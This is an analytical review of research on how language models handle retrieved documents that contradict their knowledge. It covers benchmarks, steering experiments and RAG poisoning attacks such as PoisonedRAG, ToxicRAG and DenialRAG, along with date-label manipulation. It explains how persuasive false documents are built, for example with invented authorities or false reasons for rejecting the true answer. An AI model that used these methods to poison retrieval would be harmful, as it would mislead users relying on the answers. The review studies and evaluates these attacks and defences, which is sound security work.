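Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. This is reassuring for a company whose documents are true, but it reveals less about false documents. The screening left only questions on which the model's knowledge was poor, and a model may give up a wrong guess more readily than a fact it knows well. Changed answers were also not always correct. On average, Llama 2 7B moved to the right answer in 77% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 21%.

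When a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, when asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, a model answered Beyoncé from memory, and the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test whether such mentions matter, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%, an effect they call parametric bias. This result suggests that a false sheet might be less likely to change a model's answer if it mentions the accepted figure to dispute it, although the researchers tested only true documents.

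### The size of the error and the model's confidence

A model could pass any test of resistance to false documents by ignoring every document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore also tested whether models accept corrections. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer by different amounts. They changed doses, records and news figures to between a tenth and ten times the true value. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

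The first three columns of figures below cover cases where only the model's own answer was right, and the last column covers cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Adopted the false value | Gave neither | Accepted a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
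| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o adopted false values about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore get better at rejecting falsehoods without losing its ability to learn from documents. The abstract's statement that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

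Models adopted a value from a document less often the further it was from the correct one. In one example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, at 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Wu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the words of its original answer. In all six subject areas, models adopted the document's value more often when that probability was lower.

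An attacker would therefore do best to make a small change to a fact that the model has only partly learned. The supplier's 92 °C is a fairly small change, but ethanol's boiling point is in many textbooks, so a model likely assigns the correct value a high probability. Retrieving more documents helps only partly. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted fewer false values, but their overall accuracy also fell.

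Some of the reference answers may be wrong. One published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h.

### Whether the task calls for the document or for memory

In most of these experiments, models answered a question from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task. They first asked each model, in several wordings, whether particular answers were correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's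 gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | the sentence in the passage that answers the question | the passage's |
| Context only | an answer based strictly on the passage | the passage's |
| Memory only | an answer that ignores the passage | the model's own |
| Both sources | an answer that combines the passage with the model's knowledge | both |
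| RAG | an answer that reflects two conflicting passages | both |

Contradictions made little difference to copying. In the context-only task, however, every model did worse when the passage contradicted what it knew, despite instructions to rely on the passage. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested (December 2025), scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its knowledge.

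GPT-5.2 relied too little on the passage when the task required it, but it relied on the passage too much in the memory-only task, where the prompt told it to ignore everything it had been given. In that task, it gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7% of the time when the passage plausibly contradicted it. When the contradiction was implausible, the figure was 71.8%.

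Sun and colleagues took the plausible contradictions from existing collections of questions that have more than one acceptable answer, such as questions on which Wikipedia contradicts itself. Only the implausible passages were fabricated. A plausible fabrication such as 92 °C fits neither category, so the drop to 33.7% doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is easy to fool with invented facts.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models respond to arguments. They had GPT-4o rewrite the plausible passages to explain why the contradicting answer was right. With these explanations, the score of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the context-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory-only task. Repeating the original passage until it was equally long raised the context-only score about as much and lowered the memory-only score less. On the tasks that called for both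 answers, the errors that remained after repetition tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often. A supplier might therefore gain from uploading the same false sheet several times.

One appendix table seems to reverse the effect of plausibility. It covers only questions that a model answered perfectly with agreeing passages, and Mistral 7B's memory-only score there is 63.5% for plausible contradictions and 45.3% for implausible ones. However, the figures look like running averages across the columns, starting from the 100% for agreeing passages. Undoing the averaging gives about 27% and 50%, close to the main results of 18.4% and 51.4%. A result from a side experiment on the wording of instructions is harder to explain. In the context-only task, Mistral did better on contradicting passages than on agreeing ones, the reverse of the main finding.

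### Whether related knowledge protects a fact

A model's confidence in a single answer is a weak guide to whether it will keep that answer when the context contradicts it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context cut accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

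Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact holds up better if the model also knows the facts around it. They built a set of 2,000 facts that don't change over time, in science, the arts, social science and sport, and wrote about eight related questions for each. They then computed what they call neighbour-consistency belief:

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = \hat{p}_* \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i^{\,1/m}$$

Here $\hat{p}_*$ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, $\hat{p}_i$ is the same share for related question $i$, and $m$ is the number of related questions. Suppose a model always gets ethanol's boiling point right but answers three related questions correctly 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. The product of those three shares is 0.216 and its cube root is 0.6, so the score is $1.0 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. If the model always got even one related question wrong, the score would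 be zero.

The misleading context was either a discussion of the question among several other AI agents or a document from a more or less respectable source. Each kind had an openly false version and a version that contained only true statements about the wrong person. For a question whose answer is Newton, the second version might give accurate facts about Leibniz, to test whether the model would name Leibniz simply because the text was about him.

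For each model, the comparison used only questions it had answered correctly every time without interference. The table gives accuracy after one piece of misleading context, for the 35% of these facts with the lowest neighbour scores and the 35% with the highest.

| Model | Other agents: low score | Other agents: high score | Documents: low score | Documents: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
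| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

In every comparison, the models still answered correctly about 8 to 12 percentage points more often on facts with well-known neighbours (the high-scoring group), although their apparent confidence had been equal for both groups. The gap widened when every other agent gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3-30B's accuracy was then 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones. Both figures rose markedly when one agent gave the right answer. The accuracy figures exclude responses that named no answer, which the Thinking model gave more often on low-scoring facts.

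Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. On the low-scoring facts, it lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy with misleading documents from 75.2% to 59.3%. Letting the model answer and then asking it to reconsider raised accuracy to 84.1%.

These comparisons can't show that related knowledge protects a fact, because facts with familiar neighbours may simply be more common in training data. Xu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had got wrong, teaching it to keep the same answer when related or general text preceded the question. Under misleading context, its accuracy averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two standard training methods. But because the training used both related and unrelated text, the gain may come partly from practice at ignoring distractions.

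### One response, two scores

A security tester wants a low adoption rate when a document contradicts a fact the model knows. Other researchers want models to answer from the document even when it is false, and they have built benchmarks that reward this. The best known, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), is designed to detect answers that depart from the supplied text. In one of its three tasks, the documents lack the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another, two documents disagree and the model should reply "conflict". The third pairs about 1,000 school science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer, and the model should give that answer.

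One question in FaithEval is why a tree branch floats on water. The true explanation is that wood is buoyant, but the explanation in the passage is that wood is magnetic, with centuries of observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders cited as evidence. FaithEval counts a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer, which here is the false one.

| Response | FaithEval | Security test |
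|---|---|---|
| Wood is magnetic. | correct | failure: adopts the falsehood |
| Wood is buoyant. | wrong | pass: rejects it |
| The passage credits magnetism, but wood floats because it is buoyant. | correct | pass if the scorer reads the whole response, failure if it only searches for "magnetic" |
| I can't tell. | wrong | pass, but the user gets no answer |

The third response would serve most readers best, but FaithEval accepts it only because its rule looks for a mention of the expected answer. Using a language model as the scorer causes other errors. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with remedies including motor oil. The expected answer was "yes", but GPT-4o rejected a response that followed the passage, because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 responses, GPT-4o agreed with human scorers less than the humans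 agreed with each other.

Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly. With the false passages, it gave the wrong answer they supported 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues call this a serious gap in faithfulness, whereas a security tester would say the model accepted false information nearly half the time. Among 18 models, all released by September 2024, GPT-4o ranked first without passages and seventeenth with them, while Mistral 7B rose from last to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third without passages and second with them, so knowing the facts doesn't prevent a model from following a document.

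However, FaithEval's prompt tells the model to use only the context. A model that answers "magnetic" may be doing what the user asked, and its answer isn't evidence that it would repeat the claim if asked why branches really float. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in instructions. Developers often include a similar line to stop a model making things up. If the pump maker's prompt has such a line, a model that answers 92 °C is following the company's instructions.

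Some evaluations adopt FaithEval's scoring without separating the two aims. *aiXamine* (2025), a test suite for safety and security, gives a model credit for strictly following the false premise. *Thomson* (2026), which evaluates models for legal work, uses the tasks with missing or conflicting answers but leaves out the false passages. Those two tasks suit both kinds of tester, because it is useful for a model to admit that the answer is missing or report a conflict, whichever document is true. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) likewise pairs passages that contain enough information with rewritten versions that don't.

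In Ming and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o reported conflicts between documents 93.2% of the time but recognised missing answers only 59.7% of the time. Phi-3-medium, a smaller model from Microsoft, reported 4% of the conflicts. When the prompt told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch for conflicts, its accuracy on ordinary, consistent documents fell from 90% to 85%.

Developers who want a model to follow the supplied text more closely can change the prompt. Zhou and colleagues introduced context-faithful prompting in 2023. It presents the passage as a person's statement and asks what that person thinks, so the model can report a claim without endorsing it. FaithfulRAG, a 2025 method, has the model write out what it learned in training, compare this with the documents fact by fact, and reason about the differences before it answers.

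### A direction that sets which source the model uses

When a document gives London as the capital of France, a model has to find both London and Paris and choose one. Minder and colleagues looked for the part of the computation that makes this choice. Other researchers had already found that some attention heads, the components that carry information between words, favour the context and others favour memory. Minder and colleagues suspected that a simpler mechanism decides between the two.

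To get a model that could reliably do both, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples. Each contained a question, a false passage, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They measured success by pair accuracy, which counts an item only if the model answers Paris when told to ignore the context and London when told to use only the context. The fine-tuned model reached about 90% on new items of the same kind.

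Next, they ran the model on two prompts that differed only in that instruction, and copied some of its activations (the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text) from one run into the other. Copying the attention outputs at layers 12 to 16 for the last token of the prompt was enough to switch the answer. The document's answer usually became probable only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the earlier layers record which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer from it.

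They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries this choice. A direction is a fixed pattern across the layer's numbers, which they write as a vector $u$ of length 1. Training adjusted $u$ until swapping only the part of the activations along $u$ between paired runs made the model give the other run's answer. To control the model directly, they removed the part of the activation vector $h$ that lies along $u$ and put a chosen amount $c$ in its place:

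$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^{\top})h + cu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If a layer had only three numbers and $u$ pointed along the first, setting $c = 6$ would turn $(2, 5, -1)$ into $(6, 5, -1)$. Minder and colleagues used $c = 6$ for the document's answer and $c = -6$ for the answer from memory.

The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% with only this one value set and no written instruction, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. Using the same direction in the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained on the task, gave 73%, well above what written instructions achieved. Versions of the model that performed the task better also had values along $u$ that were further apart under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. The same procedure found a comparable direction in Gemma-2 9B and in Mistral 7B.

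The control works best when the model can copy its answer from the document. It is less reliable when the document changes only one step of a calculation, for instance by giving 5 + 1 as 8 when the question asks for (5 + 1)/2.

The direction controls whether the model relies on the context or on its prior knowledge, regardless of which is correct. At $c = 6$ the model would accept both the supplier's false boiling point and an accurate correction, and at $c = -6$ it would reject both. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to have a model adjust the setting itself. Other researchers train models to judge when a document should be trusted.

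## False statements in retrieved documents

In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, the researchers put the false passage straight into the prompt. The pump maker's supplier can't do that. A sheet that gives ethanol's boiling point as 92 °C sits among thousands of other records, and it has no effect unless the search finds it when an engineer asks about ethanol. The application may then reorder the search results with a program called a reranker and keep only the top few. The model can accept or reject the figure only if the sheet reaches the prompt.

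Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, treated these hurdles as two conditions. The retrieval condition holds if the planted text is among the passages that reach the model. The generation condition, or persuasion condition, holds if the model gives the attacker's answer once it has the text. An attack needs both:

$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

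Only the second factor measures how well the model resists. If the search never returns the supplier's sheet, even a model that accepts every false statement it retrieves will look safe.

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts. One closely matched the question so that the search would retrieve the text, and the other, written by a language model, supported the false answer. With five such texts per question in collections of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from the models of the time. Applications also often retrieve about five passages, so the planted texts could be all the model read, and their repetition of the claim may itself be persuasive.

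### One document per question

A supplier who uploads a single sheet can't outnumber the genuine records. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one document and presents the correct answer as outdated. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced AuthChain, whose single document supports the false answer with a chain of evidence and an invented authority. In 2026, two groups compared both attacks with their own and with a one-document version of PoisonedRAG.

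Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, built each false answer into a story about experts changing their minds. The document gives the accepted answer, describes an invented discovery that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly accept the new answer. For example, Greg Wise played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but one document claims that archives have since reassigned the role to Hugh Grant, who was also in the cast. They tested this on four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three standard collections.

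| Questions | Attack | A planted document ranked first | False answer adopted, range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG, one document | 90% | 30–46% |
| Natural Questions | ToxicRAG | 47% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG, one document | 100% | 22–46% |
| HotpotQA | ToxicRAG | 71% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG, one document | 79% | 34–43% |
| MS-MARCO | ToxicRAG | 61% | 61–63% |

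PoisonedRAG's documents did better in the search but worse with the models, so a document can rank first and still fail to persuade.

The search was too easy in two of the three collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only about 120 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the passages searched were false. MS-MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 genuine passages, and a ToxicRAG document reached the top five for only 66% of questions. Since the models gave the false answer to 61–63% of all questions, they must have adopted it in more than nine out of ten cases where they could have seen it. The lower success rate on MS-MARCO is therefore mostly due to the search missing planted documents, and is little evidence that the models resisted them. Each result comes from a single run, and the same DeepSeek model wrote the documents and judged the answers.

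In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted documents that name the correct answer and give a false reason for rejecting it. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, for fear of making the model more likely to give it. For example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, but the planted document gives 24 and attributes the lower figure to lists that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

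Kortukov and colleagues' experiments had suggested that naming the correct answer in order to deny it would backfire, because models kept a wrong answer more often when it also appeared in the document. But those documents contained no argument against the model's answer. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their documents, the success rate on four models fell by 17 percentage points on average. When they kept the denial but didn't name the correct answer, it fell by about 9 points. A false sheet that mentions 78 °C in order to dispute it may therefore be more dangerous than one that leaves it out.

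### Whether newer models resist better

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested eight models and kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before they planted any false statements. The table shows their success rates, averaged over the same three question collections.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one document | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
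| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues call the first four models cost-tier and the last four frontier. DenialRAG's average success rate was about 84% on the cost-tier models and 53% on the frontier models. CorruptRAG's fell less, from 77% to 65%. The groups aren't divided by age, since GPT-4o, a frontier model, came out more than a year before GPT-5 mini, a cost-tier one. OpenAI's larger models also didn't improve steadily. GPT-5.2 adopted false answers more often than the older GPT-4o under every attack in the table. GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG better than any other model but adopted CorruptRAG's "outdated" story 79% of the time.

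Their explanation is that a model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but its training doesn't cover later changes. This is plausible for a price or a job title. It is less convincing for the length of a television season that ended years ago, although a source might still correct an old mistake.

The scoring probably exaggerates some of these rates. It counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even when the model mentions it only to reject it. Lu and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether the response adopted the false answer. For one-document PoisonedRAG on Llama 3.1 8B, they found success rates of 22–34%, compared with 47–56% in the DenialRAG experiments. The search programs and document collections also differed, so scoring may explain only part of the gap.

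### Harmful documents about health

In most of the experiments in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) skipped the search and gave the documents directly to the model, which isolates the documents' effect on its answers. They used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Each question came with web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful, and with false documents that language models had written in six ways.

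The table shows how often GPT-5, the newest of six models, gave the medically correct answer when a neutrally worded question came with one document.

| Document | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Harmful web page, reworded by a model (two methods) | 55.9%, 57.7% | 90.7%, 85.5% |
| Helpful web page with its facts reversed | 37.1% | 82.9% |
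| New text modelled on harmful pages about other questions | 25.3% | 73.6% |
| New text modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.5% | 59.1% |
| New text written from only the question and the false conclusion | 2.6% | 31.1% |

The documents that models wrote from scratch did far more damage than the harmful pages people had published. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a model writing from scratch can argue more fluently and cover the topic more broadly, whereas a reworded page keeps the original's weaknesses.

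Without a document, GPT-5 was almost as accurate on general health as on COVID-19, but false documents misled it much more easily on general health. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models especially hard against misinformation about the pandemic. The result also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a model is harder to mislead about a fact when it has learned related facts.

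Mixing true and false documents helped less than the paper's abstract implies. When given a false document about general health that was written from scratch, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 1.7% of the time, even when the wording of the question leaned towards the truth. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% if it came before the false one and 45.0% if it came after. The model scored 92.5% with no documents, so the helpful document recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

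The balance of helpful and false passages mattered more. When eight of ten passages were helpful and came first, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right. When eight false passages written from scratch came first and two helpful ones followed, it was right on at most 4.3% of the general health questions. In another test, a reranker chose the ten passages from the whole collection. For general health, about 94% of its choices were false texts written by models, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. However, these texts made up about 77% of the collection, so even a random choice of passages would probably have been mostly false.

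The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Amirshahi and colleagues wrote one version of each question that leaned towards the truth and another that leaned away from it. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health was 92.5% when the question leaned towards the truth, 88.9% when it was neutral and 66.7% when it leaned away. A helpful page raised the last figure to 93.0%. With a harmful web page, the three figures were 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6%, in the same order.

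Amirshahi and colleagues say that this order held across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a harmful page about COVID-19, did best when the question leaned toward the wrong answer. The effect may also partly be deference to a doctor, because in the templates, users who believed in a treatment said their doctor had recommended it, while doubters had only "heard" about it.

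Amirshahi's 2026 thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, extends the work to checking scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours in the news. The five models in the second study often reversed their verdicts when given evidence for the opposite side. The order of the documents also affected their verdicts, though it had made little difference to answers to the health questions.

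### Real pages that mislead

Researchers produced all the false documents described so far, except the harmful health pages, to deceive a model. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead used Reddit posts that people had written for other people. Their benchmark, RAGuard, pairs 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates with 16,331 of these posts, and takes its verdicts on the claims from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. GPT-4 judged each claim using one post as its only context, and the post counted as misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict. By this measure, 11% of the posts were misleading, 16% supported the right verdict and the rest were unrelated.

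| Model | No posts | Five posts found by search | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| OLMo 1B | 56.9% | 49.7% | 44.0% |

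Every model did worse with search than without it, although the prompt warned that the context might be wrong. GPT-4o, o4-mini and Llama 3 lost less than two points. The search returned at least one misleading post for 44.8% of claims.

With only misleading posts, average accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. (The paper reports an average relative drop of 46.5%, which matches its figures only if OLMo is left out; with all eight models it is 43.5%.) The scores are low partly because Zeng and colleagues selected posts that had misled a model. The posts also cover only 788 of the claims, which may be harder than the others. But GPT-4o, which is closely related to the model used to select the posts, lost less accuracy than most, so the drop isn't due only to that one model's weaknesses.

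Many of the posts contain no outright falsehood. Models treated opinions as evidence, for example by taking a user's complaint about high taxes as confirmation of a claim about a tax rise. They also matched numbers regardless of what the numbers described. One model used a post about a cost of $300 million to support an unrelated claim about $300 billion.

Zeng and colleagues gave 64 of the claims to four people, first without a post and then with one. The two who knew only the basics of politics did better with the posts, and two experts from neighbouring fields did about equally well both times, whereas the models did worse with the posts. Four readers are too few for a reliable comparison, and they had the advantage of more specific instructions. They were told that posts could be supporting, misleading or irrelevant, and that very few were irrelevant, while the models received only a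 general warning. Still, the exercise shows that the posts don't inevitably mislead a wary reader.

### Misleading with true statements

Suppose the pump maker's supplier uploads ten accurate reports about seals that lasted for years and none about the seals that leaked. An engineer who asks whether the seals are reliable will get a misleading answer, even though the reports contain no false statements. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) studied this kind of selection on 452 contested questions, using 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The attacker adds accurate passages that all favour one side.

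An adoption rate can't measure the result, because there is no false value to adopt. Wu and Saxena instead measure how far an answer moves from one side of a debate towards the other. They take several passages with different views on the same question and compute an embedding $E(d)$ for each passage $d$. They then find the direction $u$, a vector of length 1, along which these embeddings vary most. Since the topic is the same throughout, this direction should mainly reflect which side a passage takes. A passage's polarisation score is its position along that direction:

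$$\mathrm{PS}(d) = u^{\top}E(d)$$

The bias is the score of the model's answer with the planted passages minus its score without them. The scores agreed closely with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly 350 passages supported or opposed a position, with an average rank correlation of 0.91.

The effect of false statements in retrieved documents depends mostly on which documents are retrieved. When Wu and Saxena planted ten passages supporting one side of a question, these pushed nearly all the relevant genuine pages out of the top five results, so the models never saw them. The models' answers shifted toward the side the retrieved passages supported, even though they were prompted to think critically. The shift was similar in size for Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1.

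Wu and Saxena also ran the passages through an automatic fact-checker, WikiCheck. It reached no verdict on about 70% of the sentences in both the planted and the genuine passages. Of the rest, it rated 73–79% of the planted sentences and 63% of the genuine ones as supported. The planted passages were not perfectly accurate by this test, but a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject many ordinary Wikipedia pages.

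The method works less well when a question has a settled answer, such as the boiling point of ethanol, because it is hard to mislead people about such a fact with true statements. On two other datasets with narrower questions, between 20% and 44% of the planted passages did not take a clearly different side from the genuine ones.

### When a false statement fails

Knowing a fact protects a model only if it uses that knowledge. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested AstuteRAG, a published method in which the model compares the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before answering. With GPT-5.2, this cut DenialRAG's success rate from 62–77% across three question collections to 8% on each. GPT-5.2 evidently knew most of the correct answers it had been abandoning. Mistral 7B still adopted the false answer 75–86% of the time, perhaps because it knew less or was worse at making the comparison.

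Contradicting documents help most when they clearly outweigh the false one, as in the health experiments. Retrieving more text may not help by itself. Zhurekbay and colleagues put a DenialRAG document into the prompt with up to 19 genuine passages, and its success rate stayed between 83% and 93% on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Moving it to a different position among five passages made little difference. Many of the genuine passages may not have mentioned the correct answer, in which case they would not have contradicted the false document.

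Models reject implausible values more often, as in the ClashEval experiments. The attack studies barely test this, because a sensible attacker avoids such values. Lu and colleagues asked a model to choose plausible false answers, and the *Chicago Fire* document is off by only one episode. The success rates in these studies therefore apply to false statements that a reader might believe.

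## False dates, sources and authors

A supplier can mislead the pump maker's assistant by changing only the date on a product sheet. Suppose a 2021 sheet gives 120 °C as the highest safe temperature for a seal, and a corrected sheet from March 2026 lowers the limit to 90 °C. A supplier with old stock to sell could upload the 2021 sheet again, dated October 2026. The assistant would then retrieve two sheets that disagree, and the wrong one would look newer.

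Whoever supplies a document controls its date and author fields but not its source field. Researchers test how much such labels matter by changing only the label and keeping the text the same.

### Exchanging the dates on two pages

In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models a yes-or-no question and two web pages, one arguing for each answer. They put a publication date under each page's title, recorded the model's answer, then swapped the dates and asked again. They ran each prompt with the pages in both orders and put answers that depended on the order in a separate category.

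On a real controversy, a model might rely on what it learned in training, so Chiang and Lee also used 125 questions about things GPT-4 had made up. For each question, GPT-4 wrote one page for each side. One question asks whether the "PantheraX genome project" has edited leopards' genes to prevent a disease. The project doesn't exist, so no model can know anything about it and neither answer is correct.

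Their first measure is the flip ratio, the share of questions whose answer changes after the exchange. Let $A_q(v_1, v_2)$ be the answer to question $q$ when the "yes" page has label $v_1$ and the "no" page has label $v_2$. Over a set of questions $Q$,

$$\text{flip ratio} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[A_q(v_1, v_2) \neq A_q(v_2, v_1)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

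A high flip ratio doesn't show which way the answers moved. In one setting, 73.6% of Llama 3 8B's answers changed after the exchange, but it answered "no" to 21.6% of the questions both before and after. Its answers were unstable, but the dates didn't push them towards "no" overall. Chiang and Lee therefore also used McNemar's test to compare the share of "no" answers under the two arrangements.

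The table shows the results on the invented questions when models answered in one word and the prompt stated today's date. One page was dated April 2020 and the other April 2024.

| Model | Answered no when the "no" page was newer | Answered no when the "yes" page was newer | Flip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.8% | 20.0% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.2% | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 32.8% | 66.4% |
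| Llama 3 70B | 99.2% | 54.4% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100.0% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100.0% | 96.8% | 3.2% |

The effect was smaller when the prompt didn't state today's date. GPT-4-turbo's two figures were then 76.0% and 42.4%, and the dates hardly affected Claude 3 Haiku. When models explained their answers, they often gave the date as a reason. GPT-4-turbo mentioned it in up to 93.6% of its responses.

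### Whether newer models still go by dates

All of those models came out in 2023 or 2024. The results of later experiments are more complicated, partly because the models had to do different things with a date.

The reranker can be a language model, so a date may also affect whether a document reaches the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each query. They then dated the passages one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the lowest, and had the models rank them again. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. These averages probably overstate the preference for new documents, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates and even random reshuffling would have made their average date later. The models were also from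 the same generation as Chiang and Lee's.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a date that should make no difference to a model's answer. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the true time of its last edit and a collection date, which records when someone fetched that version and has no bearing on how current the text is. One question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for as of 16 July 2025. The older version names the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins. The researchers gave one version a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates.

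Across 595 pages, five open-weight models gave the up-to-date answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the older version had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The matching date was the earlier of the two, so the models weren't simply choosing the latest date. On a separate set of 128 pages, they still lost 38 to 51 points when told not to choose by collection date.

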